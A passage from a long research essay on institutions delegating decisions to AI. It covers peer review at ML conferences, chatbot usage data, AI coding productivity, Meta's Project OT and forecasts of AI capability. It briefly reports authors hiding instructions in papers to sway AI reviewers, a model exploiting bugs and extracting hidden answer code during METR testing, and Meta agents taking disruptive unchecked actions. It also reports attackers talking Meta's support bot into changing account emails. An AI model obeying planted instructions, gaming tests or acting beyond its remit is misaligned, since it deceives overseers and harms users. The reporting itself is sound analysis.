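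A more serious problem is that authors can manipulate AI reviewers. Some have hidden instructions in their papers that ask AI reviewers for praise, which most conferences forbid. Baumann and colleagues showed that authors may not need such tricks. When the researchers had an LLM rewrite papers without improving the science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Conferences generally let authors use AI to improve their writing, so a ban on this kind of rewriting would be hard to define. If AI scores counted towards acceptance, authors would have a strong reason to tailor their writing to the AI reviewer.

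### The rules in 2026 and the penalties

Conferences have not settled on a common rule. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with any LLM. Its *Main Track Handbook 2026* prohibits only "unsanctioned" LLMs, and the conference is running its own trial, which randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, with an open-ended AI assistant, or with one that gives more structured guidance. The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets still bans LLMs and AI agents completely.

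The main conference on human-computer interaction will try out several AI tools in its next review round while keeping people responsible, according to *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Many journal publishers ban AI in peer review, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). But at least one journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, has used LLMs to look for flaws in submissions. PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of papers, expects people to write the reviews. It is revising its policy after finding undeclared AI reviews and reviewers who posted several reviews in quick succession, according to *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026).

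The penalties can be severe. ICML found 795 reviews by 506 people who had used an LLM despite agreeing not to. It deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author responsible for reviewing on each paper's behalf was one of these people. This meant that co-authors who had done nothing wrong also had their work rejected. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference also keeps a list of people who break its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals.

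NeurIPS used similar hidden instructions in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told reporters that he had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He also objected to treating reviewers "as suspects". *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical essay on ICML's operation, argues that the process overloads people and so leads them to hand work to LLMs. The survey supports this, since many reviewers said they broke the rules because they were overloaded. Punishment may make them hide their AI use better without giving them more time.

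Opposition to official AI reviews is also less firm than the bans suggest. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported a trial of labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, and 30% opposed it.

### Whether the area chair still decides

Peer review has adopted AI quickly by the standards of academic institutions. ICML and NeurIPS both went from banning AI help to permitting some of it within a year, and AAAI produced nearly 23,000 official AI reviews in a day. Overload drove much of this change, as it did in content moderation. But the conferences let AI provide only part of the advice and left the formal decision to people.

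So far, AI help does not seem to have changed acceptance decisions much. Kim and colleagues took the ICML papers whose authors would accept either policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the conservative one, which banned AI. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. Reviewers used AI less under the ban, according to Pangram, so the similar rates are not just a result of everyone ignoring the rules. But some reviewers broke the ban, and the other policy allowed only limited help, so the trial cannot show what would happen if AI wrote most of the reviews. An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery*, concluded that AI-assisted reviews raise scores and acceptance rates, but it analysed past reviews and did not assign AI use at random.

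How often an area chair faces mostly AI-written reviews depends on how common they are. The table assumes four reviews for each paper, about the average at ICLR 2026, with AI-written reviews spread at random:

| Share of all reviews written by AI | Papers with at least one | Papers with three or four |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Sem-Detect's estimate) | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 21% (Pangram's estimate) | 61% | 3% |
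| 50% (hypothetical) | 94% | 31% |

On either current estimate, most area chairs can still compare an AI-written review with several written by people. If AI wrote half of all reviews, almost a third of papers would have at most one human review.

That would weaken the area chair's judgement even if nobody changed the rules. A flaw that three people find independently is probably real, but three reviews from similar models may share a mistake. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resemble one another more than human reviews do. An area chair who doesn't know that AI wrote the reviews could mistake repetition for independent agreement. AAAI's labels prevent this for official AI reviews, but not for reviews secretly written with AI.

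The area chair can check by reading the paper, but 16 papers at three hours each would take 48 hours of unpaid work, so many will rely on the reviews. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the ICML survey, 75 had used an LLM for their duties, and at least 33 had used one to combine the reviewers' views. ICML had given them no specific guidance. If AI both writes and summarises the reviews, the area chair may only be approving a decision that AI has drafted.

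Human sign-off might then protect authors as little as it protected the scholars whose humanities grants ChatGPT had flagged. An AI-written Community Note at least needs approval from people with different views, but whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on one area chair.

AI may also take over earlier decisions. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used LLMs to screen papers before review, and that conferences rarely disclose such automation. If no person has to confirm a failed screening, an AI system can reject a paper before any reviewer or area chair considers it.

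## What people use chatbots for, and whether it matters

Peer reviewers give chatbots demanding work, but they are a tiny minority of users. One argument for a slow handover is that most people use AI for entertainment, so institutions will take a long time to trust it with serious decisions. But even if most people do use it that way, institutions could still come to trust it sooner.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

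*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI. The team randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. The team tested the method on public conversations that people had also labelled.

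The researchers asked the model whether each message was likely to be part of someone's job. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counted as work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" did not. The non-work share of messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025.

Over the same year, however, the number of work messages sent to ChatGPT more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Their share fell only because other messages grew eightfold.

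The topics don't look much like entertainment. The last two figures in the table are averages for the whole period, and the others are for mid-2025.

| What the user wanted | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | about 29% |
| Information | 24% |
| Writing, editing and translation | 24% |
| Images and other media | just over 7% |
| Technical help | about 5% |
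| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

Requests for tutoring or teaching alone made up 10.2% of messages, about 25 times the share for games and role play.

These categories describe what people asked for, not why, so they cannot give an exact figure for entertainment. A question about the plot of a film counts as information, and a fan's story about its hero counts as writing. Some of the use in the three largest categories is therefore leisure.

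But much non-work use is serious. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour and in every month, and people wanted advice as well as information. A non-work message can also concern a decision about content. Community Notes contributors are volunteers, so if one of them asks ChatGPT to draft a fact-check, a classifier that identifies paid work would probably label the request as non-work.

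### Why other studies get different answers

The share of non-work use depends heavily on which product researchers study. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes M365 Copilot, the version Microsoft sells to companies, as used almost exclusively for work. OpenAI's figures leave out its business and education plans, so they miss much of the most serious use. They also leave out users under 18, who may use ChatGPT more for fun or homework.

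The share of conversations that count as work also depends on how work is defined. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified most of 37,845 Australian conversations as work, but it included academic tasks. If Chatterji and colleagues had counted tutoring as work, their non-work share could have been up to ten percentage points lower. The Australian conversations also came from a free chatbot whose users had agreed to let researchers collect them, and those users may differ from typical ChatGPT users.

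Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. They recruited participants on a website for small online jobs. Many were students, and participants were less likely than adults in general to have office jobs. Coursework was about as common a use as work.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on its chatbot Claude, also separates coursework from personal use. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, leaving work at about 46% (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic attributes the change partly to student holidays and partly to new, more casual users. According to the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), people turn from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investment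 advice at weekends.

| Study | Conversations | Share outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT, June 2025 | 73% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | ChatGPT histories from four countries | 55–64% personal, plus coursework |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude's website | 42% personal, 12% coursework |
| Anthropic, June 2026 edition | Claude chat and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks | About 35% personal on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends |
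| Ma and colleagues | Australian users of a free research chatbot | Under half, with academic tasks counted as work |
| Counts and colleagues | Microsoft's Copilot for companies | Almost none |

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use of consumer accounts followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI also publishes *Signals individual data*, which now runs to September 2026, but warns that these figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

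### Companions, pictures and the case for entertainment

A widely cited ranking by Zao-Sanders (2025) puts therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. He collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues believe the sample is unrepresentative, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them after a divorce than about one that shortened an email. Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages would be about 50 million a day at June 2025 volume, which could supply plenty of such stories.

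Personal conversation is also growing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, without asking for information or help with a task, rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in all four countries over three years. This category is broader than companionship, since it can include small talk or a complaint about a bad day.

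The figures for ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot leave out conversations on companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which are built for people who want an artificial friend. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite studies in which users formed lasting relationships with companion apps and grieved their loss. These studies show how much the apps can matter to people, but they don't measure how many people use them.

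OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) calls multimedia the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The worldwide share is only slightly higher than in mid-2025, and it includes practical requests, such as asking what a photographed form means. These figures exclude separate image and video generators, as well as companion apps. Entertainment may therefore make up a larger share of generative AI use than the chatbot studies suggest, though some people use the same generators to make advertisements or teaching materials.

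### Counting users, messages or minutes

The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of product. Suppose 49 people each have two short conversations with a chatbot in a week, with four messages in each. One other person has two role-play conversations of 100 messages each. If a role-play message takes two minutes to read and answer and any other message takes one, the week looks like this:

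| Unit | Questions | Role play | Share for role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 49 | 1 | 2% |
| Conversations | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| Messages | 392 | 200 | 34% |
| Minutes | 392 | 400 | 51% |

The numbers are invented, but the same problem may affect OpenAI's estimates. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each conversation, so a long role-play session had the same chance of selection as a quick question. They weighted the sample to match each day's total messages, but this alone does not correct for differences in length between conversations on the same day. Role play may therefore make up more than 0.4% of messages, and probably an even larger share of the time people spend chatting.

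Heavy users can also skew the results. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, people had 162 conversations on average, but the median was only 60. A total across all conversations therefore mostly describes the heaviest users, whose habits may not be typical.

Counting messages also understates delegation. In the June edition of the Economic Index, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work for long periods without human input, a typical session that produced a blog post took one human prompt. If people produced ten posts each way, the delegated posts would be half of the output but only 7% of the messages.

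Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents' working hours at Anthropic passed those of the human staff in March 2026. Few organisations resemble an AI developer, and the article notes that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Still, counting only the staff's messages would miss most of the agents' activity.

### How often people hand over a whole task

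People can use a chatbot for work without delegating the work to it. In Anthropic's *Economic Index*, the closest measure of delegation is the share of "directive" conversations, in which a user gives Claude a complete task. A 2025 edition reported a rise in that share from 27% to 39%.

Anthropic also reports a broader category of "automated" conversations, which also includes those where the user only sends back corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. These made up 45% of the November 2025 sample, while people worked more closely with Claude in 52%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. PPC Land reported that the collaborative share was 53% by February 2026, so delegation in ordinary chats had stopped growing, at least for the moment.

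Programming use may still have been growing elsewhere, because users were moving this work from the chat window to tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5, and the average rating is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more when they do the same kinds of task. Some gap remains even when the same class of model does the work, so the product's design seems to affect how much people delegate.

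ChatGPT's consumer data show less delegation over time. Requests to produce something or perform a task fell from about 46% of messages in July 2024 to 35% a year later, while requests for information and advice grew. Some of the fall may be due to programmers moving to other tools. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a shift "from asking to doing", but its main evidence was that people ask for finished output more than twice as often at work as outside it, which does not show a change over time.

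Even when people ask ChatGPT for finished output, such as a press release, they may still be the ones who decide whether to publish it.

### Whether leisure use slows serious delegation

Someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday poems doesn't learn how to check whether it has applied a rule correctly, and risks little if the chatbot makes a mistake. Two findings fit the view that such use does little to make people ready to delegate. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants, the share of conversations that delegated a task did not grow over three years. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, weekly use of AI nearly doubled, but people hardly became more comfortable with AI-made news.

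Experience may even make people more careful. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier used it more for work than newer users, but were much less likely to hand over a complete task. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself, after adjusting for the task, country and other factors. These users may have learned to stay involved, but they may also have been more skilled from the start, and the comparison leaves out people who were disappointed with Claude and stopped using it.

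The opposite view is that leisure use builds a habit that later spreads to serious tasks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Someone who starts with recipes may later ask for help with a tax form or a report for her employer. But OpenAI's figures do not show how many of the added tasks were serious.

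Leisure use can also help fund and train better models. A subscriber pays the same fee whether she asks for a poem or a contract, and OpenAI can train its models on messages from users who have not opted out. But serving free users costs money, and image generation uses computing power that could serve business customers, so the net effect on how fast models improve is uncertain.

The public's habits mostly don't determine how quickly platforms delegate decisions to AI, although both views assume they do for institutions in general. Meta could deploy its moderation models, and X its AI writers, even if users didn't trust chatbots or had never tried one. The figures for consumer ChatGPT use don't include any of the decisions these systems make.

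A decision's importance also has little to do with its share of chatbot traffic. Justin Fox gave ChatGPT 1,162 descriptions of humanities grants, and the risk to those grants did not depend on how many other people used it for recipes. Even if he had sent each description separately on a single day, they would have been about one in every two million messages ChatGPT received on an average day in June 2025.

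The public's habits matter more where individuals choose for themselves whether to rely on AI. An editor who enjoys making pictures with ChatGPT at home may still refuse to let it choose the front page, so the entertainment argument is right that the popularity of chatbots is weak evidence that newsrooms are ready to delegate. But someone who asks an answer engine about an election is already delegating decisions about content to AI, even though researchers studying chatbot use would classify the question as "not for work".

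## Does working with AI save enough effort to speed up delegation?

The other main argument for a slow handover is that employers gain little from AI if checking its work uses up most of the time it saves.

The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where software records every step. Programmers also make a decision much like a moderator's. They normally read each change a colleague proposes to a program and accept or reject it.

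### The slowdown of early 2025 and what followed

The best-known result in favour of this argument is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

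In a trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Checking the AI's work was part of the problem. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might still help in smaller or less familiar projects, and that better models might soon help in these projects too.

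METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had grown, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks for that reason, and one completed none of the tasks he or she had to do without AI. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is larger.

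People report much higher figures when asked directly. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an unnecessary interactive chart. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

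### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the program.

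The company reached the goal in ten months. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, so developers did not reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Other things changed in the same months, so he and his colleagues cautiously estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Conditions were also unusually good, since the company did not limit spending on AI tools and much of its code was recent. In older code, the gain from adopting AI was small and could have been due to chance.

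Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

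These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Human reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

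The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from 22,000 developers, whose bugs and review times grew several times faster than their output. Human review dropped at this company, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that it also generally declines in public AI software projects as signs of automation increase.

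This company dropped many of its human checks, but the argument for delay assumes that an employer will keep paying for checks that use up the savings.

### Where the extra output stalls

Among developers in general, most of the extra code never becomes a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. With all types of AI tool combined, developers saved 180% more sets of changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (versions ready for people to use).

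The comparison between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates the loss, because the 180% includes agents that work alone on a task and the 30% does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot publish software themselves. Without them, coding activity rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

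Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They model each step with a standard formula from economics. A simplified version, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of work arriving from the step AI has sped up, and H is the human effort at the next step. The exponent −3 matches the paper's estimate that A and H are poor substitutes for each other (an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25). If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Raising A to 2.8 (180% more code) raises output only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. But if the company doubles the human effort as well as raising A to 2.8, output reaches 2.27.

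A company that wants more than a small gain must therefore hire more people for the later steps or stop relying on people there, which is usually cheaper.

Removing that bottleneck would not guarantee success, because customer demand can also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and its figures may not apply outside programming.

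### Profits, pay and working hours

Gains that stall before the final product should also be hard to find in company accounts, and they are. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit was flat at 37%. Respondents may not know exactly what AI contributes to profit, and existing gains could have grown without changing the 37%. But even without a wider effect on profits, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

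Pay and working hours have barely changed either, in the data so far. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including journalism, and linked the answers to official records. Chatbot users had the same earnings and hours, on average, as comparable non-users, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models* (2025), put the average time saved at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

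Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks because of AI, including checking its output. The records end in December 2024, before the newer coding agents and before Meta gave LLMs much of its reviewers' work.

Pay and hours are also poor measures of delegation. An editor who lets AI choose half of her headlines may work the same hours for the same salary, and the study would find no effect even though AI was making many more decisions.

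### Meta's Project OT

Meta is the strongest example of disappointing productivity coinciding with a retreat from automation. In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives decided that AI agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Their plan, called Project OT (Organization Transformation), would shrink many teams. Reuters reconstructed it from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*, product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five people. Layoffs would come in two rounds, in May and November. Meta confirmed that it had considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, but said it had never intended to cut the whole company by that much.

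The agents produced plenty of code. Changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, but new or improved features for users rose only 36%. Infrastructure work does not always produce a visible feature, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable, but they resemble the pattern Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub.

Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent on them rose 70%. An internal post in April blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". If the figures cover the same systems, incidents per code change fell by more than half. As with Meta's moderation, a lower error rate could still mean more errors for people to fix.

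Small teams also have fewer people to handle emergencies. In the engineering newsletter *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Gergely argues that a team needs at least six engineers to share emergency duty properly. A team of three to five would be too small even if its AI agents wrote excellent code.

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round of layoffs. The next day, Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. In July he told staff that progress with AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", but he predicted benefits within three to six months.

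Poor results may not have been his only reason for changing course. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* says Reuters could not establish why he did so, and describes open revolt among employees and doubts among investors about Meta's spending on AI. More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition against software that tracked their mouse movements to train AI, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document*.

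Meta did not slow down in moderation. By June, a month after Zuckerberg dropped the second round, LLMs had replaced about half of the company's human review requests. Much of the difference probably comes from the work itself. A model's verdict on a post can take effect immediately, but new code is useful only once it works with the rest of Meta's software and has been released. Moderation is also made up of separate, countable items that Meta was already paying contractors to review.

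Mistakes in the two kinds of work also harm different people. Faulty code can take down a service that earns Meta money, while a wrongful removal mainly harms the person who wrote the post. But AI decisions about users can harm Meta too. In June, hackers exploited its AI support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account. According to Gergely, they only had to ask the bot to replace the email address on the account.

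### What it costs to keep a person checking

Low productivity can encourage a company to delegate more, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a moderator costs 25 cents per post and an AI system costs 1 cent. Having a person check the AI's decision costs 20 cents, because she still has to read the post and think about the rule.

| How much a person checks | Cost per post | Saving compared with a moderator |
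|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 21 cents | 4 cents |
| Half of the verdicts | 11 cents | 14 cents |
| One verdict in ten | 3 cents | 22 cents |
| None | 1 cent | 24 cents |

If the company checks every verdict, it saves only 16% of its costs, and a study of its productivity would find a modest gain. Cheaper AI would hardly help, since the company would save only 5 cents even if the AI were free. Checking one verdict in ten saves 22 cents, more than five times as much as checking them all.

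The incentive to check less is even stronger if AI slows people down, as it did in METR's first trial. Suppose checking a verdict costs 30 cents, more than judging the post from scratch. If checking every verdict loses 6 cents per post, a cautious company might give up on AI. But checking only one verdict in ten still saves 21 cents per post, so a less cautious company might keep the AI and drop most of the checking.

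A company could also have a second AI system check the first, much as the software company in He and colleagues' study added AI reviewers. This would raise the cost from 1 cent to 2, but two similar models may make the same mistakes.

These savings don't account for the cost of additional errors. Suppose the AI gets 8% of posts wrong on its own and 4% when a person checks every verdict. Checking a random tenth of the verdicts leaves an error rate of 7.6%, which is 3.6 more mistakes per 100 posts than full checking. At the original prices, reducing the checks saves the company $18 per 100 posts, so it still saves money overall if each additional mistake costs it less than $5.

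For a newspaper, one invented quotation can lead to a libel claim that costs thousands of times more than an editor's time to check it. A social network that wrongly closes a shop owner's account may lose a few cents of advertising, while the owner loses a week's income. Unless a court, a regulator or a public scandal makes the network bear more of that loss, it has a financial reason to stop human checks long before its AI is as accurate without them as with them.

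## What forecasters expect, and what the measured rates imply

Companies have reasons to drop human checks, but forecasters disagree about when they will, mainly because they disagree about what limits delegation. Some think it is the models' abilities, so they expect people to hand over work soon after AI can do it. Others think institutions change slowly however good the models are. A third group worries that institutions will hand over many small decisions, each for a good reason, without anyone deciding how much to hand over in total.

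### If delegation follows capability

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems over a hundred software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, mostly by paying people to do them. It then fits a curve relating task length to the AI's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long the AI can work alone.

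*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of leading models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the measure's limits. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results. The human times are for people new to the project, who work more slowly than experienced employees. METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and, in one task, extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended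 heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where software can check the answer but did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

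Those judgement tasks resemble decisions about content more closely than programming does, because no program can check whether a moderator has misread a joke. Task length hardly matters in moderation, since if a moderator needs two minutes for a post, the work is far shorter than the 110-minute horizon of 2025. But that horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no decision.

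The AI Futures Project uses such measurements to forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had expected AI programming tools to improve more slowly.

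In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the present speed-up, the simple version is:

months until Automated Coder = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (u − 1))

The formula assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles every five months and that the milestone arrives when programmers work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. These are Kokotajlo's estimates. He puts the present speed-up at 2 and treats 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial with programmers, as roughly the minimum. Counting from August 2026, the choice of starting value moves the date by about two years:

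| Present speed-up | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | spring 2028 |
| 1.2 (high end of METR's trial) | 6.6 | spring 2029 |
| 1.04 (low end of METR's trial) | 8.9 | spring 2030 |

The three forecasters also compared events with *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead was more cautious and gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

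Kokotajlo has since become more alarmed. In November he expected the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That month, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

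Ramez Naam, a critic of these forecasts, compares them with data on how AI companies' own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times tasks using people new to a project, and an expert may work up to ten times faster. Naam's OpenAI figure depends on his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

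If Naam is right, companies will take longer to automate research than Kokotajlo expects. Naam's figures give less reason to expect a delay in automating moderation, because even nine minutes is longer than most posts take to judge. The 80% success rate is a greater obstacle, since a platform that got a fifth of its decisions wrong would do worse than Meta says it does now.

### If institutions adopt slowly

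The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion can be slow even when invention is fast, because firms have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes.

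*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the view that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and applies this even to a future AI that improves itself. A court, an employer or a regulator can therefore still slow delegation after a model is good enough for the work.

Radiology is a common example. Prospect reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists were still responsible for diagnoses despite the heavy use of AI. But the number of scans may also have grown, so the clinic could have delegated part of each diagnosis to AI and still needed more radiologists.

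Surveys of American firms also suggest gradual adoption. According to the US Census Bureau, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. But these figures don't measure how much work each firm delegates to AI. Meta, for example, would have counted as one firm using AI both before and after it gave language models half of its reviewers' workload.

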